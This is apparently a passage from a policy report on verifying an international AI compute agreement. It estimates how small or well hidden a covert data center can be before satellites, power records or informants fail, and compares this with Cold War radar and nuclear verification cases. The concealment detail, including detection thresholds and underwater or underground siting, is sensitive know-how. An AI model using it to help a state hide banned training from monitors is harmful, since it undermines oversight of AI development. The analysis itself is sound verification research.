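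Even in the United States, where companies advertise their projects, experts disagree about what is under construction. Sightline counted about 5 GW of the capacity due in 2026 as under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that for themselves. Sightline and Knuhtsen's group may define their categories differently, but an international monitor would have to settle such disputes before it could accuse anyone.

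## How small or well hidden can a site be before detection fails?

Satellites can't reliably find unconcealed sites smaller than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has established a size above which monitors can be sure of finding a site that a state deliberately hides. Koopmanschap and Barten reach both conclusions by examining which outward signs remain as a facility shrinks.

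### From 100,000 chips to 100

| H100-equivalents | Power | Approximate cost | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | $3.5–4 billion | Very large arrays of chillers or cooling towers | Power plants, heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | $350–400 million | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings, some factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | $35–40 million | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
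| 100 | 0.1 MW | $3.5–4 million | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The costs are scaled from two real sites. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* puts a campus in Virginia at 88,000 H100-equivalents and $3.1 billion. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* puts one in Portugal at 32,000 H100-equivalents and $1.3 billion.

Sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to miss. The Virginia campus has 82 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI could tell that one of its buildings was running because the cooling fans showed up as a coloured blur in a satellite image.

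A site with 10,000 chips still has to get rid of 10 MW of heat, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. However, the survey behind these figures excludes factories, many of which also have cooling towers.

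A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that sit on a roof or a concrete pad. Buildings with central chillers contain 19% of American commercial floor space, so this equipment attracts little attention. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and nothing on the outside distinguishes it.

Detection weakens sharply below 10 MW because smaller sites use a different type of cooling equipment, one that is common on other buildings. Power records also become less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At 0.1 MW, millions of ordinary American businesses each use a similar amount of power. Small sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer documents, so informants and paperwork are less likely to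 reveal them.

These small sites still matter because 1,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. That is the lowest level at which any of the proposals would ban training a new model.

Scher and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They call data centers with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably "relatively easy". They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. However, they assume that a country's own authorities do much of the searching. Those authorities can require owners to report their chips, go through sales records and interview the technicians who build data centers. This would work well against a company that defies its government. But they acknowledge that a government can undermine the search if it is the violator. Foreign monitors then have to rely much more on what they can see from outside.

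The limit also depends on power rather than computing speed. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. If that continued for five years, a 10 MW site with the newest chips could hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. An agreement that stopped chip development would prevent these efficiency gains, and a violator using a hidden stock of old chips would not benefit from them.

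### The evidence behind 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10 MW figure with a test by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher. In 2025, Clymer published a program for recognising data centers in satellite images. It recognised every data center above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

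Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites above 10 MW the sample contained, and a perfect score on a small sample proves little. A program that recognises 90% of such sites on average would have a 12% chance of recognising every site in a sample of 20 (0.9²⁰), and about a 0.5% chance in a sample of 50.

Four misses are also too few to show that the program always fails on small sites. If it recognised half of them, it would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The largest miss was 3.2 MW, so the results do not show what happens between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the program might work well at 5 MW.

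The test also cannot show how well the program would detect a covert site. Researchers can score the program only on buildings whose purpose they already know, so every data center in the test is one that somebody has found.

Recognising a data center in a given image is also easier than finding one in a whole country. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as expecting to miss some sites because no news story, rumour or existing database mentions them. The owners of such sites may not be hiding them.

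One small test can therefore show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but it cannot establish the smallest detectable site. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar point and add that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in public research. Ten megawatts is still a plausible rough guide because the change in cooling equipment between 5 and 10 MW independently supports it. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that power use would reveal a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. Clusters of this size worry them because 20 networked together would equal one site of 100,000 chips.

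### Why most alarms would be false

Koopmanschap and Barten also do not report the program's false-positive rate, the share of other buildings it mistakes for data centers. In a nationwide search, this rate can matter more than the share of data centers it detects.

Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 large buildings with substantial cooling equipment, after removing all declared data centers from the list. Five of the buildings are covert AI sites, and the screening method recognises all five. The number of false alarms is then:

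false alarms = 9,995 innocent buildings × false-positive rate

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 5 | 83% |

If a method correctly cleared 99% of innocent buildings, 20 out of every 21 alarms would still be false. The monitor could not practically inspect all 105 flagged buildings, because that would take 15 years at seven inspections a year, the number the United States sought in the 1963 test-ban talks.

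Smaller sites are harder to detect because more ordinary buildings resemble them. About 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, so about 30,000 in every million could pass for a 1 MW data center. With 100,000 candidates, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and the method would probably still miss some covert sites.

If the monitor can also see power records, and only 5% of the innocent buildings that raised an alarm have a suspicious load, the 100 false alarms fall to five. Half of the remaining alarms would then be real. The combination is this effective because Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent. But both methods can be wrong about the same building. A refrigerated warehouse has large cooling units and uses power day and night, so it could look suspicious on both checks.

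Watching construction reduces the number of false alarms because the monitor has to check only new buildings. Suppose construction began on 500 of the 10,000 candidates in the past year, including all five covert sites. A 1% false-positive rate then produces only about five false alarms, even without power records. The monitor loses this advantage if the violator puts its chips in an existing building.

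### When a state hides the site

All these estimates become less reliable if the violator tries to avoid detection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the upper end would be hard to hide. They also describe their analysis of deliberate concealment as under-investigated and very uncertain. The range matters because a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

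Chip records put a rough upper limit on how much computing capacity could be hidden. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million H100-equivalents to a specific company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace most of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt and be as conspicuous as the largest commercial campuses, so the limit is more useful for the total across all hidden sites, which could be ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred of 10,000.

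Baker and colleagues doubt that satellites would find a well-hidden site. But they point out that hiding a data center probably costs more and involves more people than building one openly, and that each extra person is a potential informant. Large AI projects already involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers.

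A secret programme would use a smaller group and watch its members closely. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the research and engineering, leaving fewer people who could reveal the programme. The site would still have to be built and maintained, so construction workers and suppliers could become relatively more important as sources.

### Under water

An underwater data center consists of sealed steel capsules on the seabed, cooled by seawater and connected to shore by cable. Microsoft ran one off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, with 864 servers using 0.24 MW. The Chinese company Highlander now operates the only commercial ones. Its newest facility, off Shanghai, is only partly submerged and was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

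Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a frontier model with 100,000 H100-equivalents housed in capsules on the seabed. They estimate that the cluster would need 150 to 200 MW. At 2 MW per capsule, that means 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares, far more than anyone has built.

Such a cluster would be hard to detect once it was running. Most coastal waters would dilute its heat until the warming at the surface was smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Detection is more likely in shallow, calm water. Satellites have followed the warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface.

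Underwater microphones have a slightly better chance. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the country's electricity supply, and Teague and colleagues think a sensor could pick up the cluster from about 5 to 20 kilometres away. A country's territorial sea extends about 22 kilometres from its coast, so the sensor would probably have to be inside it. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the sound alone would not identify a data center. An underwater drone could map the seabed with sonar and find the capsules, but an agreement would have to permit such surveys, though refusing them would itself attract suspicion.

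Cameras and radar cannot detect the capsules at these depths, but they can detect the shipyards that build them and the ships that install them. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need pressure-resistant hulls similar to those of the capsules. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the large power cables that such a site needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help find those that stop.

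Imaging can become useful again when the site needs maintenance. Large training runs often need someone to reseat a connector or clean an optical fibre, and with current designs a crew has to bring the whole capsule to the surface first. A state could install many spare parts to reduce visits, but this would make the project slower and more expensive.

Monitors can detect the installation only if they are watching when it happens. If a ship laid the cable before the agreement took effect, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project, they would have little evidence to work from. Monitoring shipyards could also become less useful if many of them mass-produced capsules.

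Teague and colleagues still consider an underwater site less likely than an underground one or one that looks like an ordinary factory, because both alternatives are much easier to maintain. They expect the land-based sites to be easier to hide during construction but easier to detect in operation. This comparison is a judgement, because they studied the underwater case in detail and the two alternatives only briefly.

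### Under ground

The best public evidence on underground construction comes from nuclear programmes. It suggests that monitors can see a large excavation from above but may be unable to tell what it is for.

Builders normally make a large underground facility by digging an open pit, constructing the building in it and covering the building with earth, according to NTI's *Commercial Satellite Imagery*. Iran built its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz this way. A satellite that passes over while the pit is open can photograph the pit and the building inside, and an analyst can learn much more from those images than from images of the finished site.

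Tunnels hide more of a facility, but satellites can still see the piles of excavated rock. Analysts have followed the work at Pickaxe Mountain, about a mile south of Natanz, by satellite since tunnels were discovered there. The openings were 6 metres wide and 8 metres high, according to UNB's *Pickaxe Mountain*, an Associated Press report. Experts at the James Martin Center, a non-proliferation research group, used the size of the rock piles and other satellite data to estimate that the facility was 80 to 100 metres deep. Another research group thought it could be deeper.

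Analysts have also used images to judge whether the site is finished. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that analysts did not consider the site operational in June 2025, and that construction visible that September supported this view. In 2026, crews paved the internal roads, reinforced the tunnel entrances and removed excavated rock, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*. CSIS saw no increase in security and only construction vehicles, which suggested that the site was not yet ready to enrich uranium.

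But even after this observation, CSIS could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into the mountain. In an earlier analysis, CSIS had found at least three possible explanations for the activity there, including the centrifuge assembly plant that Iran originally planned. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said satellite images could not settle the question and called for international inspectors to visit, although his government was barring them at the time.

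Analysts could at least narrow down the possibilities at Pickaxe Mountain, because a large tunnel next to an enrichment plant is suspicious whatever it contains. An excavation for a data center need not be near anything related to AI, and from above it could look like a mine, a road tunnel or a military bunker.

When reports described a building in Myanmar as a possible secret centrifuge plant, satellite images helped show that this was unlikely. According to NTI, the building looked exactly like other factories built by the country's military industries, and crews would normally have dug a large pit for an underground plant. Analysts could make this argument because they knew how such plants are usually built, but no comparable record exists for secret underground data centers.

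Sensors on the ground can pick up vibrations from digging, or later from pumps and fans. Scher and Thiergart warn that these signals may not be enough to distinguish a data center from other underground construction. The sensors must also be close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten see them as a way to check a suspected location rather than to search a country.

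## When would a violator need no new construction?

A violator needs no new construction if it already has enough chips in a building with power and cooling. It might use a declared data center for a banned training run, or a secret site finished before monitoring began. Watching for construction may still help if the violator hid only the chips, because it would then need somewhere to run them.

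### A declared data center turned to a banned run

Declared data centers hold far more computing power than a violation requires. A three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.16% of the 20.2 million that existed worldwide at the end of March 2026. A three-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 1.6%. The first phase of Colossus 2 had 278,000 H100-equivalents, so xAI could do the 10²⁶ FLOP run with less than an eighth of them.

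Suppose inspectors could account for 99% of the work on all declared chips. The unexplained 1% would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in two weeks. No single violator controls all of that capacity, but a state with a tenth of the world's chips could misuse its share, 20,000 H100-equivalents, and finish the run in just under five months. Nothing would change outside the buildings, so only monitoring inside the declared sites could catch the run.

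A state could also stop pretending to comply, expel the inspectors and use all its declared chips for training. With a million H100-equivalents, it could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. Tom Davidson, a critic of *Plan A*, calls such chips "dry tinder". *Plan A* lets the world's stock of chips keep growing and restricts what developers do with them, so a breakdown of the deal would free an enormous amount of computing power at once. The AI Futures Project says a version that limits the stock of chips is worth exploring, partly because it would be easier to enforce.

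In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader went further and proposed destroying a large share of existing chips, along with the factories and the most advanced chipmaking machines. The reader estimates that rebuilding the supply chain and training leading models again would then take 10 to 20 years, even in an all-out race. Under that agreement, a violator would need new construction, and monitors would have years to notice it.

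But destroying the declared chips makes hidden ones more valuable. One of the scenario's authors replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips gains little while lawful developers have far larger clusters, but might gain a lot once the world has given those clusters up.

### Chips set aside before the agreement

An agreement between rival powers would probably take months or years to negotiate, which gives each side time to hide chips. Companies have already used shorter notice to prepare for export controls. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, American plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the rules came out in December 2024, and Huawei stockpiled a year's supply in the meantime. Huawei also used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that are combined with this memory to make an AI chip.

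Some chips may also be outside the country that controls them. FDD (2026), a policy brief from an American think tank, describes a gap in US export controls that allowed Chinese companies to buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. It is unclear how many they bought. Chip orders from Southeast Asia surged in the year before the brief, but the region was also building many data centers, so the surge alone doesn't show that anyone was hiding chips. New guidance from the US Commerce Department lets companies that bought controlled equipment without a licence keep using it until further notice. Before any search could begin, an agreement would have to settle which government must declare such chips.

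Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search for old chips has to succeed only once, because the hidden stock cannot grow if the agreement tracks every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. The parties would declare most existing chips themselves, and monitors would search for the rest.

Those first declarations are a weak point. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the parties to *Plan A* would still have to trust each other's account of the chips they started with, although the plan's supporters say it requires no trust. Friedman is right about the importance of the starting count, because even perfect tracking of new chips would never reveal 50,000 chips that a party left out of its declaration.

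However, hidden chips are useless while they are in storage. If the violator has to build a site for them after the agreement begins, monitors can still see the construction, though they lose the evidence from chip purchases. Fitting out an existing building could take as little as four months, which is how long xAI's first site in Memphis took.

### What chip ownership records show

By March 2026, Epoch AI had traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but the number of physical chips is different. The world total is probably much higher now.

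The other 4.5 million chips include some that belong to smaller companies. A regional cloud company that never publishes its purchases could legitimately own thousands of them.

Most of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents are therefore probably in ordinary commercial use. But a violator needs only a small share. One percent, or 45,000, would be enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months.

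The 15.7 million chips with known owners could also be used for covert training. The records show who owns them, but an owner can move them, rent them out or report them as broken. If the violator is a state, the owner may be a company that has to obey it. So Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of about a million hidden chips holds only if the traced chips are where their owners say they are, which inspectors would have to check by counting them on site.

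### Sites finished before anyone was looking

A state that expects an agreement could finish a secret data center first and then leave it out of its declaration. It would have cleared the land, put up the steel frame and brought in the chillers before monitoring began.

Satellite archives preserve some evidence of construction done before an agreement. The Federation of American Scientists reconstructed the early work at Ajman from images taken before the public announcement, and Epoch AI has dated land clearing at many sites long after it happened. A monitor could list the large buildings that gained cooling equipment in the five years before the agreement and require an explanation for each.

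In the earlier example of a national search, there were 500 new candidate buildings a year. Going back five years would mean checking 2,500 candidates. At a 1% false-positive rate, that would produce about 25 false alarms, compared with 5 for a single year and 100 for all 10,000 buildings. High-resolution coverage is patchy, though, and the archive may not contain a clear view from the months when the site was easiest to recognise.

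An older building is harder to find this way, because the archive may show only a factory that has stood there for decades. A refit may add chillers, as it did at Alibaba's site in Zhangbei. If the building used to be a cryptocurrency mine, it might already have the power connection and some of the cooling.

Even if a search of the archive succeeds, it gives no warning time in the sense used so far, because the cluster can already run. The monitor has to find the site and stop the work before the developer finishes training. A single run could take days or weeks. The AI Futures Project argues that a secret programme aiming at much more powerful AI would take far longer.

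### How much could China hide?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, estimates how much computing power China could divert before a deal. According to the scenario's supplement on covert projects, as quoted in a comment on the AI Futures Project's follow-up post, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal, with 80% confidence. The median estimate, before any later detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

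The estimate assumes that China begins a year in advance and organises the diversion competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. It counts a diversion as successful if the United States lacks "unambiguous evidence of violation", even if American intelligence strongly suspects it.

The median estimate of 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents would be more than 7% of the world's stock in March 2026, but only about 0.75% of the roughly 200 million that the scenario assumes by the start of 2029. An earlier deal would leave fewer chips to hide, but also less time to set up the tracking that the estimate depends on.

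The percentages also depend on whose chips are counted in the total. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, treats the 1.5% of existing chips that the parties would fail to track down as a share of China's computing power, while the supplement's interval is a share of the world's computing power. If China had a tenth of the world's chips, hiding 1.4% of the global total would mean hiding 14% of its own chips, but hiding 1.5% of its own chips would mean hiding only 0.15% of the global total.

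Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the authors' case, report that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that states could declare. That is reassuring about the overall balance of power, but 1% of the March 2026 stock could still support six simultaneous three-month training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

The table shows how quickly chip stocks of different sizes could finish a banned training run, assuming 40% utilisation and all the chips working as one cluster.

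| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the chips without a traced owner | 45,000 | 64 days | 21 months |
| China's secret project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 6 days | 58 days |
| All chips likely to remain unaccounted for | 1,000,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| Median estimate of what China could divert | 1,500,000 | 2 days | 19 days |

A project of the median size could therefore break the highest proposed ban within three weeks of switching on.

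### Why the authors expect a hidden project to be slow

The paper is less concerned with a single banned training run than with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It argues that a secret project would need many years to build it, because the research takes a great deal of computing power and the project would have little compared with its lawful rivals.

In the comments on *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the authors says that the project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the deal. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold reduction makes AI-driven research progress six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds for a 30-fold reduction, the slowdown is:

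slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ 14

A project that was one year from superintelligence when the deal began would then need about 14 years, or between 6 and 22 years at the ends of the interval. Alexander likewise reports more than a decade.

If monitors had a 20% chance of discovering a secret project in any given year, a one-month project would escape detection 98% of the time, but a ten-year project would escape only 11% of the time. During a ten-year project, monitors could miss the entire construction phase and still have years to find the site through informants, power records or the disappearance of people from ordinary research jobs. The chips would also wear out. One reader in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks most would fail after about five years of use. If so, a ten-year project would need replacements from a supply chain that the other side was watching.

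In the comments on *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, the author says that a secret project would struggle to use lawful AI systems for its research, because monitors would check what those systems were doing. The author estimates about a 10% chance that a secret project reaches TED-AI (AI that outperforms top human experts) undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal itself collapses or seriously weakens by then.

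The 10% figure combines staying hidden with making fast enough progress. It could mean that monitors would probably find the project, or that they would probably miss it but the project would be too slow to matter. It is therefore weak evidence that detection works.

According to the scenario, these odds make a secret project not worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog disagrees, arguing that China might sign the deal mainly to slow the United States and run a secret project as a bonus. A small chance of success could then be enough, though China would still have to weigh the consequences of getting caught.

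The team reports that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that their uncertainty remains substantial. Much of that uncertainty comes from the speed of progress in algorithms, the methods that determine how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of computation.

### Would better algorithms reach the hidden project?

*Plan A* requires developers to share all their AI research, so that each country can see what the other is doing. Critics object that a secret project could use that research too. It would have to find its own chips, but it would get the ideas without doing the research itself.

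The paper accepts that algorithms spread, unlike chips. It therefore proposes letting lawful developers improve their models mainly by using more computing power, while regulators hold back new algorithms. As long as this works, lawful projects get further ahead and publish relatively little that a small secret project can use.

One critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that regulators could control algorithmic progress. In the critic's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a training method that seems only to make its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, but by the time the American regulator raises this with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. The critic thinks such regulation would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and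 trusts governments much more to control physical objects such as chips and factories.

Researchers might also suddenly publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for superhuman AI, and then the 30-fold shortage of chips would hardly matter. Replying to a similar question in the comments on *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, the author says that such jumps have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests that they are hard to find. Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computation. If that is right, a small project would benefit from only part of the published research it read.

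A secret project might also develop banned methods on its own. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's follow-up post asks what would prevent this. An agreement can forbid lawful laboratories from pursuing a promising method, but everyone will still know it looked promising. The secret project's shortage of computing power would slow this work too, so the authors' estimate partly accounts for it.

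The critics have the stronger argument on one point. The estimate of more than a decade depends on very little outside progress reaching the secret project. If regulation of algorithms lets more through, the estimate could be far too long, even if monitors know exactly how many chips are missing.

### Algorithmic progress during a build

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. In other words, a developer needs only a sixth of the computation to reach the same ability a year later. Over an 18-month build, the reduction is:

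6^1.5 ≈ 15

A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train when a violator breaks ground would take about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the building is ready. Training it in three months would then require about 2,200 H100s instead of 32,000, and the training run would be legal under a ban that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement must keep lowering its threshold to cover the same dangerous abilities, which makes hidden sites increasingly hard to find.

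An agreement could change how fast algorithms improve. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, so limits on large experiments would probably slow progress, as would a ban on some kinds of research. But *Plan A* would allow AI systems as capable as top human experts, which could speed up research if regulators let them work on algorithms.

The table compares the current rate with two slower ones. The middle column assumes that regulation halves the rate, the largest slowdown the critic of *Plan A* thinks possible. The last column is for a secret project that has to make its own discoveries. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one author imagines such a project making algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient over about ten years, or 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year.

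| Time | Sixfold a year | Half that pace | Secret project on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (refit of an existing building) | 1.8 times less computation | 1.3 | 1.1–1.2 |
| 7 months (fast build) | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.1–1.3 |
| 18 months (median build) | 15 | 3.8 | 1.4–2 |
| 5 years | about 7,800 | 88 | 3–10 |

The five-year figure in the first column is only an extrapolation, since nobody knows whether progress could continue at that rate for five years. A violator with a small cluster may also gain less from large experiments.

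The dispute over leaks matters because, at the same rates, leaks could save a secret project years. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, they would make up for a 30-fold shortage of chips in less than two years. At half that pace, it would take almost four years. Without leaks, a secret project would need 7 to 15 years, by which time many of its chips might have failed.

Algorithmic progress also gives a violator a reason not to build. If progress continued at sixfold a year, after 8 to 11 months a 10 MW site could train a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP. Sites of that size are about the smallest that satellites reliably find. Most large data centers take longer than that to build, so a violator that could wait might do better to put its chips in an existing factory than to build a new site.

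## Has watching construction worked in arms control?

Monitors have caught several large violations of arms control agreements during construction, but the disputes that followed lasted years. The United States found an illegal Soviet radar about four years before it expected the radar to operate, but getting the work halted took more than four years. Warning times have varied more for secret nuclear sites, from years at one Iranian plant to none at a North Korean one.

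### A treaty that relied on slow radars

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles. A country could produce interceptor missiles fairly quickly, but it also needed large radars to track incoming warheads, and those took years to build in the open. Colin Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1988) to President Reagan enclosed a staff paper reporting that all the agencies considered the treaty's limits on radars essential, because slow construction would give warning that one side was preparing a nationwide defence.

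The treaty could not ban large radars altogether, since both countries used them to warn of a nuclear attack. As the State Department (1972) explained to President Nixon, new early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they could do little to help defend the interior. There was also a general size limit for phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. It used a simple measure:

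potential = mean emitted power (watts) × antenna area (square metres)

The limit was 3 million, calculated as a radar's mean power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. An antenna of 30 by 40 metres, the size of the transmitters on the Soviet Union's main new early-warning radars, would reach it at a mean power of only 2.5 kilowatts. Radars for tracking objects in space were exempt.

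The two countries also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide anything from them. The treaty's definition of missile-defence components included those still under construction. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, would discuss suspected violations.

### Krasnoyarsk

In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a new series of early-warning radars, including one near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). An American satellite detected the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983. It was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory.

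*Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a formerly secret report by the National Photographic Interpretation Center, describes a transmitter building with a complete frame and equipment already covering about three quarters of the antenna's height. Clouds hid the receiver building in the first image. The center's analysts compared the site with two similar radars whose progress they had followed, and estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier, around the first half of 1981.

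That estimate may be slightly too long. The analysts' figures imply that construction of one of the two comparison radars, at Pechora in the north of European Russia, started in late 1974, but Podvig, who used Russian sources, gives September 1975. The other comparison still supports an age of about two years. The Americans had therefore missed a long period of work on a building that would eventually be 86 metres high, probably because they had little reason to examine that part of Siberia.

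Once they had found the radar, they could tell from its shape that it was built for early warning, which was illegal at that location. Its antennas tilted back at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, whereas those of the radars that guided interceptors around Moscow tilted back at 25 or 30 degrees.

The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission that autumn. Soviet negotiators replied that the radar would track objects in space, a use the treaty exempted. The two sides argued about the building's purpose for six years.

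The Soviets chose the site mostly to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet officials. A legal site near Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure, so the defence minister and the general staff preferred the cheaper inland site. The space-tracking story was partly true, because such radars can do both jobs. In an internal note from December 1986, later published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that the radar contradicted the treaty, but the Soviet government continued to deny it in public.

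The Soviet Union made concessions slowly. In October 1985 it offered to stop building its Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States gave up two radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 it let an American congressional team visit the site, and in October it halted construction without conditions. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

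Reagan's advisers disagreed in 1988 about whether to declare a "material breach", which would have entitled the United States to suspend parts of the treaty. Opponents pointed out that nobody had proposed suspending anything, so a declaration without action could look weak. Two days before leaving office in January 1989, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time left to make the change, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

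The Soviet Union agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. In October, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze called the radar an open violation of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that demolition had only just begun in May 1990. That was almost seven years after the discovery. The United States had refused to conclude a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted that treaty.

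The discovery came slightly too late to meet the timing condition. In 1985 the radar was expected to start operating in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. That implies a build time of about six years. The detection lag was 2 to 2½ years, and the United States needed another 4¼ years to get the work stopped, for a total of 6¼ to 6¾ years.

The radar was far behind schedule, however, and the congressional team found buildings that were still years from operation. The sister radar at Pechora took nine years, and at that pace Krasnoyarsk would have opened around 1990. The response was in time only because construction was even slower than American analysts had expected.

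Halting the work did not restore the original situation either. According to the 1988 staff paper, the construction already completed had shortened the warning time for any future attempt. The Bush administration later insisted on enough demolition to restore that warning time. A half-built data center would also shorten the warning time if its owner agreed to stop building but kept the shell, the substation and the chillers.

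Radars have also become much quicker to build. A Russian military spokesman said that prefabricated modules had cut the time needed to deploy a new early-warning radar from five to nine years down to 12 to 18 months (The Moscow Times, 2013). A treaty with the same radar rules would give far less warning today.

### When a state must report a nuclear plant

Most states have agreed to report new nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so the agency does not have to rely on satellites to learn about them. Code 3.1 of a technical supplement to each state's inspection agreement sets the reporting deadline.

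The 1976 version of Code 3.1 normally required states to report a plant at least 180 days before it was due to receive nuclear material, so a plant that took five years to build could go unreported for the first four and a half. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2009), the IAEA found that this left too little time to prepare inspections. Its governing board changed the rule in 1992. Under modified Code 3.1, a state must provide a preliminary design as soon as it decides to build or authorises construction, whichever comes first, and then send updates as the design and construction proceed.

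A country can break the modified rule before there is anything to photograph. Iran announced a power plant at Darkhovin but did not give the IAEA a preliminary design until September 2009. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) found that this delay broke the rule, although construction wasn't due to begin until 2011.

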